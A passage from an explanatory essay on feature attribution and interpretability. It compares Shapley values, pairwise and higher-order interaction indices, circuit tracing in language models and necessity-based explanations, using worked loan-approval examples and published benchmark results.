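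The first feature's Shapley value doesn't distinguish the two cases either, because it is 0.125 in both. Only the second feature's value differs, at 0.125 in the first case and −0.375 in the second, so we have to look at the second feature's attribution to learn what happened to the first.

Oh tested the labels on random forests, boosted trees and neural networks fitted to artificial data with known logic. The labels were right for 74% of redundant cases and 76% of gated cases. Interaction values alone were right for 0% of both, because the rule Oh used to translate them into roles could not separate redundant features from gated ones. When Oh also supplied the sign of the other feature's own effect, the interaction values did better than the labels overall, with 91 to 94% correct against 86 to 88%. However, that version requires specifying which feature is the partner, which a user would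 not normally know.

Shapley quantities can also produce the same labels. Oh combined a feature's separate effect and its pairwise interactions with the sum of the attributions of all other features, then applied the labelling rules. This was 88 to 91% accurate with no information about the partner, although a version based on exact tree calculations reached only about 80% and missed most reversals. So Shapley methods can supply the information, but a list with one number per feature doesn't. When Oh trained a classifier to predict the labels in real data from the SHAP value alone, it was right 37% of the time, compared with 47% for always guessing the most common label.

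In the same data, about half of the pairs with nearly equal SHAP values had different labels. Even among pairs that shared a feature, 36% did. For example, alcohol content had SHAP values of 0.170 and 0.175 for two wines, but it acted alone in one prediction and was amplified in the other.

A random forest that predicts insurance charges provides an example close to Dancy's intensifiers. Smoking alone raised the predicted charge by about $18,800 on average for the smokers Oh examined. The other features increased this effect by about $7,200 for smokers with a body-mass index of 30 or more and reduced it by about $8,800 for the rest. The first group had only seven people, so the amounts are rough. The baseline also affects whether we say that obesity intensifies the effect of smoking or that a lower weight attenuates it. Only the intensifier would appear against a baseline of thin people,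 but both appear here because Oh compares each person with a mixture of past cases.

Oh's default threshold for a negligible effect is a tenth of the standard deviation of the model's output. With that threshold, the labels agreed 95% of the time with those calculated from the true formula, but with a threshold ten times smaller, agreement fell to between 60 and 70%. Oh tested only tabular data with at most 226 features and did not test whether the labels help people. Each label also treats all the other features as a single block. In the forgery example, income would be labeled inactive because it has no effect either alone or in context. Its label would not show that income had been worth 4 together with verification until the lender found the forgery.

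### Defeat inside a language model

Researchers also calculate attributions between the internal parts of language models, where one part often determines whether another has any effect. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method developed at Anthropic. A language model has two main kinds of layer, attention layers, which move information between words, and multilayer perceptrons, which process the information at each word separately. The method replaces the perceptrons with a network that imitates them using units that are easier to interpret. The researchers call these units features, but "internal features" is a better name here because they are patterns of activity inside the model, not parts of its input.

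For a given prompt, the method draws a graph of how the internal features affect each other and the next word. The attribution from one to another is

A = a·w

where a is the activity of the first and w is the weight of the connection between them. The incoming attributions add up exactly to the input of the receiving feature, which becomes active if that input is above a threshold. As a check, Ameisen and colleagues removed internal features from the model and compared the effects with the influence that the graphs assigned. The rank correlation was 0.72, which is good but leaves room for wrong explanations of particular prompts. Errors also grew as the effects passed through more layers.

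The attributions add up because the researchers hold the attention patterns fixed. An attention layer passes on the information at a word multiplied by the amount of attention the word receives, and both can change with the prompt. We can do the same to the loan example by fixing V at 1, which turns 4·I·V into 4·I. Income then gets the whole 4 and verification doesn't appear. These weights match the loan officer's, but the explanation no longer shows that they hold only when income is verified. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which uses a similar method, calls the result "a complete additive explanation". *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) more accurately says that the direct effects are exact but omit the influence of internal features on attention patterns.

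This omission can remove the most important part of an explanation. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a text that mentions visiting Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", and the model continued with "Sally". The graph traced this output to the earlier "Sally" but didn't show why the model attended to that word rather than another. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B but left out the step in which the model identified 1945 as the correct year. Ameisen and colleagues say this limitation makes the graphs "essentially useless" for many prompts.

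Claude 3.5 Haiku provides a case that resembles a disabler. It has internal features that promote a "can't answer" response, and these are active by default when a user asks a question. Features that represent familiar people or known answers suppress these default features. The model therefore answers a question about Michael Jordan but apologizes when asked the same question about the unknown "Michael Batkin".

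A sum followed by a threshold is enough to let one consideration disable another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that any question adds 3 to the input of a "can't answer" feature and a familiar name adds −5. If the name is unfamiliar, the feature's activity is 3. If the name is familiar, the input is −2, which is below the threshold, so the activity is 0. At the input, the familiar name looks like a rebutting defeater that outweighs the question. But it affects the activity as a disabler would, because it cancels the question's contribution and does nothing further. Whether one consideration outweighs another or switches it off can therefore depend on which stage of the calculation we examine.

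The graph for the Michael Jordan question doesn't show any of this by default, because it includes only active features and the "can't answer" features are inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about known and unknown people. *Do I Know This Entity?* provides separate evidence that recognition has a causal role. It identifies directions in a model's internal activity that indicate whether the model recognises a person or a film. Adjusting the activity along these directions could make the model refuse questions about things it knew or invent facts about things it didn't.

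*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from Anthropic, fills part of the gap concerning attention. It breaks down attention scores, which a model calculates by multiplying a *query* from the word receiving information by a *key* from each word that might supply it. Apart from some error terms, queries and keys are each sums over internal features. Multiplying them out gives one term for every pair of a query feature and a key feature, much as (a + b)·(c + d) has four terms. The terms still add up to the score, but each one now belongs to a pair of features.

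The pairs can show relations that are missing from any list of single weights. When Claude 3.5 Haiku judges whether a banana is yellow, some attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, respond to agreement between the two words, and others respond to conflict. The pair "yellow" and "banana" raises the score of the first group and lowers that of the second, while "red" and "banana" does the opposite. The earlier kind of graph showed strong inputs from "banana" in both cases but did not explain why they led to "Yes" in one and "No" in the other. To test the explanation, Kamath and colleagues weakened a "yellow" feature and strengthened a "red" one in the queries of these heads, and the model's answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

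Even a complete list of pairs explains only one word's score, and the attention a word gets also depends on the scores of the other words, because the model converts all the scores into shares that total 100%. If two words have scores of 2 and 0, the first gets 88% of the attention. If the second word's score rises to 2, the first word's share drops to 50%, although none of the pairs behind its own score has changed. Kamath and colleagues can examine the other words' scores by hand, but they have no automatic way to find the ones that matter. There are also many pairs to examine. Ameisen and colleagues report about a hundred active internal features per word, which would make about 10,000 pairs for every two words in every attention head.

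Later researchers have tried to reduce the size of the problem and to explain the scores. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that makes a model's attention sparser. The resulting model needed 16.1 times fewer query–key pairs than an ordinary GPT-2 to account for 90% of the attribution. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* separates the query–key space into a few components that people can interpret, but it reports that the field still lacks tools for understanding why a model attends to a particular word.

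Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Every Component is a Lookup*, trace credit back to the words of the prompt without training a replacement network. They point out that an attention score is a sum over the contributions to the key only while the query is fixed. Some versions of their method therefore also follow the query and the *value* (the information that a word passes on), and give the key, query and value a third of the credit each, a convention like Shapley's equal split.

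One test of the method used sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", which should continue with "Alice". Earlier research on GPT-2 had found that the second "Bob" triggers a mechanism that suppresses "Bob" as an answer. In the attributions, the first "Bob" kept strong credit, but the second "Bob" lost all the credit it would otherwise get for promoting its own name. This didn't happen in control sentences with three different names. Without those controls, the missing credit could have meant that the second "Bob" was irrelevant, even though it triggers the suppression.

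## How far do real networks depart from additivity, and can scores for combinations capture it?

The 4 in the loan formula belongs to income and verification together, so one remedy is to score pairs and larger groups as well, and researchers have several rules for doing this. On language models, group scores reproduce the output better than single-word scores do, but how much better depends heavily on the task. However, the longer the list of group scores gets, the less it resembles weighing one point against another.

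### Scores for pairs and larger groups

The interaction between two features can itself depend on a third. For the lender who ignores forged documents, with the score 4·I·V·(1 − F), income and verification have an interaction of 4 without a forgery and 0 with one. The *Shapley interaction index*, which Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens introduced in 1999, averages over such contexts. For a set S of s features out of n, it is

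Σ [t!·(n − s − t)! / (n − s + 1)!] · Δ(S, T)

where T runs over all sets of other features, t is the number of features in T, and Δ(S, T) is the interaction of S when the features in T are present. For income and verification, both contexts have a weight of ½, so the index is 2.

Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) explain in *Faith-Shap* that Shapley's four axioms determine a unique set of scores when only single features are scored, but not when groups are scored too. For example, a lender might require three documents, so that the outcome is 1 if all three are present and 0 otherwise. If only single documents have scores, symmetry and efficiency force each score to be ⅓. If pairs have scores as well, the axioms require only that the three single scores be equal, the three pair scores be equal, and all six add up to 1. Scores of 0 for each document and ⅓ for each pair meet these conditions,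 as do scores of −⅙ for each document and ½ for each pair.

Every index therefore needs a further principle. Grabisch and Roubens derive the scores of larger groups from those of smaller ones by a recursive rule, and they give up efficiency for groups. The single scores in their index are the ordinary Shapley values, which already add up to the change in the output, so adding the pair scores generally gives a different total.

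Sundararajan, Dhamdhere and Agarwal kept all four axioms in their *Shapley–Taylor index* of 2020. The analyst chooses a maximum group size, also called the order. Groups below that size get their Harsanyi dividends, and groups of the maximum size also share equally in the dividends of the larger groups that contain them. Tsai and colleagues object that this favours groups of the maximum size far too much. Their index, *Faith-Shap*, also keeps the four axioms, but it chooses the scores that come closest to reproducing the value function. It extends the regression behind KernelSHAP from single features to groups, and with a maximum size of one it gives the Shapley values.

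The three indices describe the same forged application differently when the maximum size is two:

| Index | I | V | F | I and V | I and F | V and F | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | ⅔ | ⅔ | −4/3 | 2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8/3 | −4/3 | −4/3 | 0 |
| Faith-Shap | ⅔ | ⅔ | ⅔ | 2 | −2 | −2 | 0 |

The applicant's score is 0, so the Shapley interaction index misses it by 2. Faith-Shap makes the best predictions, with a total squared error of about 2.7 over the six partial applications, compared with 5.3 for Shapley–Taylor and 10.7 for ordinary Shapley values. But it gives the forgery a score of +⅔ to offset the two pair scores of −2, even though forging documents never raises this lender's score. Shapley–Taylor correctly gives the forgery by itself a score of 0, but its predictions are less accurate as a result.

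These errors disappear if the maximum size is three. More generally, Bordt and von Luxburg prove that if a model is a sum of terms that each involve at most n features, then Shapley–Taylor, Faith-Shap and their own family of scores, *n-Shapley Values*, all recover that sum exactly when the maximum size is at least n. With a maximum size of three, each gives the pair of income and verification 4, all three features together −4, and everything else 0.

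Order two is enough for the other lender, who penalises forgery with 4·I·V − 4·F. The pair scores 4 and the forgery scores −4, so the two lenders are easy to tell apart, as they were not from their Shapley values. Pair scores alone still can't distinguish a substitute from a reason whose condition is unmet.

Nobody knows the order of a trained network in advance, so Bordt and von Luxburg suggest raising the order of n-Shapley Values step by step, because the scores change only if the model contains interactions of higher order. They tried this on a random forest that predicts incomes from census data, and found that the forest relied on interactions among very many features.

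This procedure takes much more computation as the number of features grows. Twenty features form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. A text of 1,000 words has 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million triples, and an exact calculation would require running the model on every possible selection of words. Methods that go through all the groups therefore rarely handle more than about 20 features.

### Searching for the few groups that matter

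*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) assumes that only a few groups of words or sentences matter, which avoids having to go through every group. The method replaces words or sentences in a text with a placeholder, records a language model's output, and looks for a short formula that reproduces it.

The formula uses Fourier coefficients instead of dividends. A Fourier coefficient measures how much the output depends on whether an even or an odd number of the features in a set is present. For the original loan, let i, v and d be −1 if the feature is present and +1 if it is absent. The score is then

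i·v − i − v + d

which gives 2 for the applicant with all three features, as it should. The masks in SPEX sort the coefficients into batches. If few coefficients are large, most batches contain at most one of them. Shifting the masks then flips the sign of that coefficient in a pattern that identifies its set, and an error-correcting code, of the kind that engineers use for noisy radio signals, reads off the pattern. For texts of about 1,000 words this took some 43,000 runs of the model.

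Kang and colleagues tested the formula on three tasks. DistilBERT, a small model, judged whether film reviews were positive, and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters answered questions about a passage from HotpotQA or DROP. HotpotQA questions require facts from several articles, and DROP questions require operations such as counting and sorting. They scored the formula by its R² over 10,000 random deletions per text, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means it does no better than always guessing the average.

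| Task and length | Single scores (Banzhaf) | Single scores (SHAP) | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 0.84 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | −17.31 | 0.71 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | −1.09 | 0.87 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | −0.31 | 0.63 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.29 | −0.07 | 0.58 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 0.48 | −0.23 | 0.55 |

The Banzhaf column is the most informative about additivity. Banzhaf values resemble Shapley values but weight all selections of features equally. Kang and colleagues computed them by fitting a sum of feature scores to the model's output after random deletions, so they are close to the best that any list of single scores can do on this test. By this measure, about 16% of the variation in the model's output is not additive on short reviews, compared with 62% on short HotpotQA passages.

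SHAP's very poor results are weaker evidence about the models, because Shapley values weren't designed to predict the output when about half the words are missing. SHAP's regression gives most weight to texts with almost all their words present or almost all missing, while a random deletion from a long review nearly always removes about half the words.

The SPEX column also needs careful reading. A text of 12 words has only 4,096 possible deletions, fewer than the number of runs that Kang and colleagues used, so a perfect score on the shortest reviews is unsurprising. The formulas for these reviews were also long, with 370 coefficients on average, more than a third of all the possible ones. For the longest reviews the average fell to 82, fewer than the number of words, and the formulas still predicted better than a separate weight for every word. But they recovered only 12 of the 41 percentage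 points that the single scores had missed. The rest could be interactions too numerous or too small for the search to find. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail when many groups are important, so its short formulas aren't enough to show that only a few are.

The group size needed depends on the task. On short reviews, pairs were nearly enough, with an R² of 0.96 for the Banzhaf version of Faith-Shap. On short HotpotQA passages, pairs reached only 0.63, triples 0.77 and groups of four 0.84. This makes sense, since the answer to a HotpotQA question can depend on three sentences in different articles.

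For HotpotQA, Kang and colleagues also compared the groups with the sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary. SPEX recovered more of these sentences than the rival indices did, and in one passage of 128 sentences its top group contained exactly the three marked sentences. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that the annotators did not indicate how the marked sentences combine. The comparison counts how many sentences in each group the annotators had marked, so scoring the same three sentences separately would have given the same result. It confirms that SPEX finds relevant sentences, but does not show that the model needed them together.

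### Faster searches

Tens of thousands of runs are too many for a large model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number about tenfold. It trains boosted decision trees to imitate the model on a sample of deletions, then calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly. About 200 coefficients were enough to keep the accuracy of the full set. Across four datasets, the results were roughly 15 to 25% more faithful than those of a regression with one weight per feature. After a point, more data hardly improved the regression but kept improving ProxySPEX, which suggests the regression was failing because the model isn't additive, rather than for lack of data.

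The shortcut relies on a pattern that Butler and colleagues call hierarchy. If a group has a large coefficient, the groups left after removing one member usually have large coefficients too. This held more than 80% of the time in the film reviews and image captions they examined. Hierarchy doesn't imply that words which matter together also matter alone. The loan's Fourier formula has terms for i, for v and for i·v, a perfect hierarchy, although adding either income or verification alone to a blank application has no effect. Any rule that requires several features at once has this pattern. Hierarchy mainly indicates that interactions resemble AND and OR more than XOR, whose Fourier formula has a term for the pair but none for either feature alone.

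The same method can be applied to parts of a model instead of parts of a text. Butler and colleagues treated 96 attention heads in three layers of Llama-3.1-8B as the features, switched off random subsets of them 5,000 times, and each time recorded how many history questions the model still answered correctly. Choosing which heads to keep by scores for groups of heads preserved more accuracy on new questions than choosing by scores for single heads. Interactions, especially between heads in the same layer, accounted for a larger share of the effect in the final layers than in the early ones.

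*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea with ProxySHAP, a method that extracts interaction scores directly from the trees in a single pass and can then correct them using an estimate of the trees' errors. On 54 datasets of tables, images, text and graphs, its errors were lower than those of ProxySPEX and the best regression method, often by a factor of ten or more. The correction helps mainly with fewer than about 30 features. With more features, it can add more noise than it removes unless the model is run a very large number of times.

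These errors are distances from the exact interaction index, which Thies and colleagues could calculate by brute force only up to 25 features, or 33 million selections. For some larger inputs, the structure of the model allows an exact shortcut. The benchmark shows that we can now estimate the index with little computation, but not whether pairs and triples are enough to describe a given model. Many of the models in the benchmark were boosted trees, which favours ProxySHAP because it approximates models with trees, although it kept its lead on other kinds of model.

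Separate evidence suggests that the important groups are few. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) represents a language model's output as a sum of AND terms, which count if all the words in a group are present, and OR terms, which count if any of them is. In the paper's example, the joint presence of "laws", "of" and "motion" adds 0.41 to the model's confidence in the next word, "acceleration". The paper cites earlier work by Ren and others reporting that a network typically uses 50 to 150 such terms for one input. That count covers only a sample of words chosen from the prompt.

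Zhang and colleagues tracked the terms while fine-tuning models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on a particular task. Early in training, the models lost many terms. These tended to involve many words and seldom appeared in a second model given the same prompt. About half of them raised the output and half lowered it. The terms that survived involved fewer words, mostly pushed the output in the same direction, and were more likely to appear in both models. Much of a list of interactions may therefore be noise that cancels out, even if the list reproduces the output.

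### A misread trolley problem

Kang and colleagues illustrate group scores with a modified trolley problem. In the usual version, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and you can pull a lever to divert it. In their version, the trolley is heading away from the five people, and you might strain a muscle by pulling the lever because you haven't stretched. GPT-4o mini, a closed model that OpenAI released in 2024, had to say whether it is true that you should not pull the lever. It wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time.

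According to the SHAP values, the two occurrences of "trolley" pushed the model most towards the wrong answer. SPEX found a negative interaction among four words: both occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may be overfitted to the original puzzle, where those words appear together and pulling the lever is a common answer. The group score supports this explanation better than the single-word scores do, because an effect caused by "trolley" alone would not depend on "pulling" and "lever".

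Kang and colleagues did not test the suggestion on GPT-4o mini by changing the four words and keeping the rest of the puzzle. They did run one check on a small Llama model, which answered correctly only 11.8% of the time. There, SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the sentence about stretching. That sentence ought to help, because it gives a further reason to leave the lever alone, but removing it raised accuracy to 20.8%. SHAP had given positive values to many of the words in that part of the puzzle. The check shows only that a whole sentence lowered one model's accuracy, and GPT-4o mini may make the same mistake for a different reason.

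### Why attention resists addition

Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, trace some of the departure from additivity to the design of transformers, the type of network behind most language models. An attention layer takes a weighted average of information from different words, with weights that total 1. If a text is one word repeated, the average is the same however many times the word appears, so a transformer that ignores word positions gives the same output for one "perfect" as for ten. An additive model in which the word is worth 1.5 would have to output 1.5 for one and 15 for ten. Leemann and colleagues prove that adding layers cannot remove this conflict. The only additive models such a transformer can represent are those whose output is constant or depends on the first word alone.

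Real transformers encode word positions, which the proof leaves out. Leemann and colleagues argue that a network of reasonable size still couldn't undo the averaging for every possible text, and they tested this on unmodified BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2. They trained the models on data from a truly additive rule that gave each of ten words a weight between −1.5 and 1.5. When they then repeated a positive word more and more often, the transformers' outputs stayed almost constant. Simple networks without attention learned the rule well.

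However, the proof is narrower than the title suggests, because it concerns texts of different lengths. If every text has exactly 20 words, an attention layer that weights all words equally can represent an additive model, because the average it computes, multiplied by 20, is a sum. SPEX replaces removed words with placeholders, so the length of the text never changes. The proof alone therefore doesn't explain the interactions that Kang and colleagues measured, which must come from what the models learned.

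Leemann and colleagues use a weighted average instead of a sum, and give each word two scores. A word's *value* is what the model would output for that word alone, and its *importance* determines its weight in the average when other words are present. Each weight is the exponential of the word's importance, divided by the total of the exponentials for all the words. If "the" has a value of 1 and an importance of 0, and "awful" has a value of −3 and an importance of 3, then "awful" gets a weight of e³/(e³ + 1), or about 95%. The weighted average for the two words is about −2.8, whereas the sum of their values is −2.

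Averages also differ from sums when all the words favour the same output, because adding a favourable word can lower an average. If one word has a value of 3 and a second, equally important word has a value of 1, the two together score 2. This averaging rule, called SLALOM, had up to 70% less error than its closest competitor in predicting the output after up to ten words were deleted.

### When a sum is good enough

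SHAP, which gives each word a single score, still did as well as SLALOM in another of Leemann and colleagues' tests. This test measures how quickly the output changes as words are deleted in order of their scores. Finding the most influential words only requires ranking them correctly, and additive scores can be in the right order even when their sizes are wrong.

How far a network departs from additivity depends most on the task. Most words in a film review contribute to its tone on their own, with exceptions such as "never fails to impress", where single-score methods mistakenly treat "never" and "fails" as praise. A question that requires two facts from different articles is more like the lender who requires two documents, because neither fact is enough alone. For data in tables, Bordt and von Luxburg note that additive models with few interactions are often competitive with the most accurate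 alternatives. Thies and colleagues likewise found that a plain regression on single features and small groups sometimes imitated the model better than boosted trees did, at least while the number of groups stayed manageable.

Kang and colleagues measured the tone of reviews by the model's raw score, before its conversion into a probability, and Leemann and colleagues used log-odds. The interactions in these tests therefore can't come from the conversion to probabilities, unlike those in the logistic regression.

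How well a sum fits also depends on the inputs it is tested on. The R² of 0.59 for long reviews was measured on texts missing about half their words, which nobody would write and which the model may never have been trained on. A sum might predict the effect of deleting only one or two words much better, or much worse if one of them is "not". The figure is a fair measure of how well the scores predict the effect of arbitrary deletions, but a poor guide to how the model treats ordinary reviews.

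Nearly all the evidence on text comes from small or old models. BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 date from 2018 and 2019, and the Llama, Qwen and Gemma models studied have at most 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o mini is used for only one puzzle. These experiments don't show whether larger models are less additive, perhaps because they combine more information, or instead rely on fewer and cleaner groups, as the surviving terms in the fine-tuning study might suggest.

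### Are weighted combinations still a weighing of considerations?

Any value function can be written as a sum over sets of features, with the Harsanyi dividends as the weights. Saying that a model adds up weighted combinations therefore doesn't distinguish it from any other model. The description also fits a lender who approves loans by coin toss, once we have recorded how each coin fell.

One answer is that a combination of features can be a consideration like any other. If the lender merges income and verification into a single column W, the loan formula becomes 4·W − 2·D, which is additive. Whoever designs the table decides what counts as one feature, as Kang and colleagues did when they scored words in one task and sentences in another. It would be odd if this decision could change whether the lender weighs considerations. On this view, the dividends of 4 and −2 are the real weights,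 and the scores for single columns were assigned to the wrong things. Moore's organic unities fit this answer well.

This answer works well for the original loan but badly for a lender who accepts any one of three documents: a payslip, a tax return or a bank statement. If an approved application scores 1, each document has a dividend of 1, each pair has −1, and the three together have 1. Nobody weighing this loan would count "she has both a payslip and a tax return" as a point against it. The −1 corrects for double counting in the two single scores and doesn't correspond to anything that favours or opposes the loan.

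The list also depends on the notation. The payslip and the tax return together have a weight of −1 in the dividends and a coefficient of −⅛ in the Fourier formula. With AND and OR terms, the pair doesn't appear, because one OR term for all three documents is enough. All three lists predict the same decisions. If the entries were the lender's considerations, she would have seven in one notation and one in another. She has one, which is that some document proves the applicant's income, and only the OR term expresses it directly. But we are the ones who prefer the shortest list, and a list that is short in one notation can be long in another.

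The other answer is that when we score combinations, we lose the idea of a separate consideration. On a set of scales, we can add one weight to a pan and leave the rest alone. We can't always add combinations one at a time like this, because they share members. An applicant who adds a tax return to her payslip changes both the entry for the tax return and the entry for the pair. And if every possible group can have its own weight, even the most extreme holist counts as adding weights, so describing the weighing as additive rules nothing out.

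Both answers are partly right, depending on the list. A short list of groups whose weights stay the same from case to case rules out some scores. The dividends 4 and −2 determine the scores of all eight applicants, so one applicant with a different score would refute them. SPEX's lists rule out less, because each describes only one text and its altered copies, and the same group may not count in the same way in the next text. Terms that recur across models are better candidates. For example, "laws of motion" is a single consideration expressed in three words.

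The four words in the trolley puzzle might be another, since the model may have treated the puzzle, rightly or wrongly, as a familiar dilemma. People who know the dilemma will naturally read the group this way, but the score would be the same if the words had misled the model in some other way.

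## What do the weights say about what would have changed the decision?

The lender would have refused the earlier applicant, who had a recent default and a good but unverified income, even without the default. Yet the default has the entire attribution of −2. If the lender had verified her income, her score would have risen from −2 to 2 and she would have got the loan, but the missing check has an attribution of 0. If she heard that the lender refused her "because of the default", she would probably infer, wrongly, that she would have got the loan without it.

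The arithmetic is correct. Kumar and colleagues draw on research showing that people usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another. These attributions explain why she scored −2 rather than the blank application's 0, but both scores lead to a refusal. She wants to know why she was refused rather than approved. We could instead compare her with a successful applicant who has a verified good income and no default, and who scores 4. Verification then gets −4, the default −2 and income 0. The missing check now gets the largest share, but the default still gets a third of the total, even though the lender would have approved her despite the default if the check had been done.

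### Necessary and sufficient factors

A factor is *necessary* for a decision if changing it alone could have reversed the decision, and *sufficient* if it guarantees the decision whatever the other features are. The missing check is both, while the default is neither. Without the check, 4·I·V is 0, so the score can't rise above 0.

In this example an interaction separates the attributions from the decision, but the same thing can happen in a perfectly additive model. Suppose another lender gives 5 points for a good income and 1 point for a long credit history. An applicant with both scores 6. Compared with someone who has neither, her attributions are 5 and 1, whatever score the lender requires:

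| Lender approves scores above | Good income | Long history |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Sufficient, not necessary | Sufficient, not necessary |
| 3 | Sufficient and necessary | Neither |
| 5.5 | Necessary, not sufficient | Necessary, not sufficient |

Because the model is additive, the two weights and the threshold are enough to work all this out. The weights alone are compatible with all three rows.

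The single-factor explanation "approved because of her good income" is right in the middle row, where income was decisive and history didn't matter. In the bottom row it is misleading because she needed both the income and the history, and a friend with an equally good income but no credit history would be wrong to expect a loan. In the top row the explanation is wrong if it means that the income made a difference, because her history was enough on its own.

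Mistakes like this can harm applicants who are refused. Suppose someone applies to the original lender with an income that is neither good nor verified. Either gap is enough for a refusal, so neither is necessary. If the lender names only the income, she might find a better-paid job, apply again before anyone has checked her new salary, and be refused again. The lender gave her one sufficient reason for the first refusal, but she needed to know both.

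Kumar and colleagues argue that Shapley values fit badly with how people choose between necessary and sufficient causes. In an example they take from the philosopher Peter Lipton, a species of beetle grows long wings at certain temperatures if it has either of two mutations. Lipton thinks the temperature explains the long wings better than either mutation does, because neither mutation is necessary. Kumar and colleagues consider this judgment fundamentally at odds with dividing the credit among all three, as Shapley values do.

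The conflict seems smaller if we calculate the shares. For a beetle with both mutations, compared with one that has neither and lives at another temperature, the temperature gets ⅔ and each mutation gets ⅙, which is Lipton's order. For a beetle with only one of the mutations, the temperature and the mutation get ½ each. Equal shares are reasonable if the question is about that beetle alone, because both were necessary for its long wings. Lipton would still prefer the temperature, because all the long-winged beetles have it in common.

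When a decision depends on two yes-or-no features, and an applicant has both and would be refused with neither, each feature's Shapley value is the average of two numbers. With approval scored as 1 and refusal as 0, the first number is the effect of adding the feature alone, which is 1 if the feature is sufficient and 0 if it isn't. The second is the loss from removing the feature when both are present, which is 1 if it is necessary and 0 if it isn't. The average is 1/2 for both the lender who requires both documents and the lender who accepts either, so their attributions are identical. Reporting the two numbers separately would distinguish the lenders without any extra runs of the model.

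### Irrelevant features with high scores

Joao Marques-Silva and his colleagues use sufficiency to test whether attributions can be trusted. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) defines an *abductive explanation* as a set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, where removing any feature would lose the guarantee. A *contrastive explanation* is a smallest set of features that could reverse the prediction if they changed. A feature is *relevant* if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) adds that a feature is necessary if it belongs to all of them. This agrees with the definition above, since a change can reverse the decision only if it alters a feature in every set that guarantees it.

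The missing check is the only abductive explanation for refusing the applicant. By this standard the default is irrelevant, even though it receives all of the attribution.

Marques-Silva and Huang use a decision tree with four yes-or-no features that outputs 1 only if the first feature is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1. The tree could represent a program that flags a payment if nobody has signed for it and exactly one of three checks has failed. Suppose a payment has no signature but has passed all three checks, so the program doesn't flag it. Adding a signature would change nothing, but failing any one of the checks would get the payment flagged. If all 16 combinations of feature values are equally likely, the Shapley values are about 0.17 for the missing signature and −0.12 for each check, so the irrelevant feature has the largest score.

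The missing signature's score comes from how the program treats other payments. The program flags 3 of the 16 combinations overall, but 3 of the 8 without a signature, so learning that a signature is missing doubles the expected output.

To find out how common such mismatches are, Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. In 61.7% of them, an irrelevant feature outscored a relevant one for at least one input. In 11.9%, a relevant feature got a score of 0 for at least one input. The rates for single predictions are lower, because each function has 16 inputs and one failure is enough to count. Counting each input separately, an irrelevant feature outscored a relevant one in about 10% of cases and had the largest score of all in about 0.2%. Most of these functions also look nothing like trained models. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*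 (2023) proves that the reversals can occur with any number of yes-or-no features, but it does not establish how often they occur in larger models.

The problem also arises when outputs aren't just yes or no. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) gives an example with two features that are each 0 or 1. The model outputs 1 whenever the first feature is 1. Otherwise, it outputs 3/2 if the second feature is 1 and −½ if it is 0. When both features are 1, the first determines the output and the second has no influence. Yet if all four combinations are equally likely, the Shapley values are 0 for the first and ¼ for the second. The first gets 0 because it fixes the output at 1, which is ¼ above the overall average of ¾ but ¼ below the average of 5/4 for inputs where the second feature is 1, and these differences cancel. With a baseline where both features are 0, the second feature still gets the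 larger value, 1 compared with ½ for the first. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) reviews later examples in which the output varies continuously.

Huang and Marques-Silva consider the objection that relevance and attribution simply measure different things. They reply that an irrelevant feature never appears in a minimal adversarial example, meaning a smallest set of changes that reverses the prediction. Someone who wants to reverse the decision may therefore waste effort by starting with the highest-scoring feature, which could be irrelevant. This is a good reply when the question is how to reverse this decision, which is what the refused applicant wants to know.

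However, they also call an irrelevant feature "absolutely unimportant for the prediction", which is too strong for some purposes. If one of the three checks later fails, the missing signature will determine whether the program flags the payment. The missing signature is therefore relevant to an auditor who wants to know how the program treats unsigned payments. Its positive score reflects a real tendency of the program, though that tendency did not affect this payment.

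Relevance is also a very strict standard, because a set of features guarantees a prediction only if no combination of the remaining features can change it, including combinations that never occur. In a large network, one strange input may break the guarantee, so many features could count as relevant because of inputs that nobody will ever submit. The marginal value function has a milder form of the same weakness.

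The group has changed its diagnosis. In 2023, Marques-Silva and Huang called the concept of Shapley values for explainability "fundamentally flawed". *The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the problem to the usual value function instead of Shapley's rule. Létoffé and colleagues recommend replacing the expected output with a value function that is 1 if a set of features guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. The resulting scores add up to 1, and a feature scores 0 exactly when it is irrelevant. For the unsigned payment, each check gets ⅓ and the signature gets 0. For the refused applicant, the missing check gets 1 and the default gets 0.

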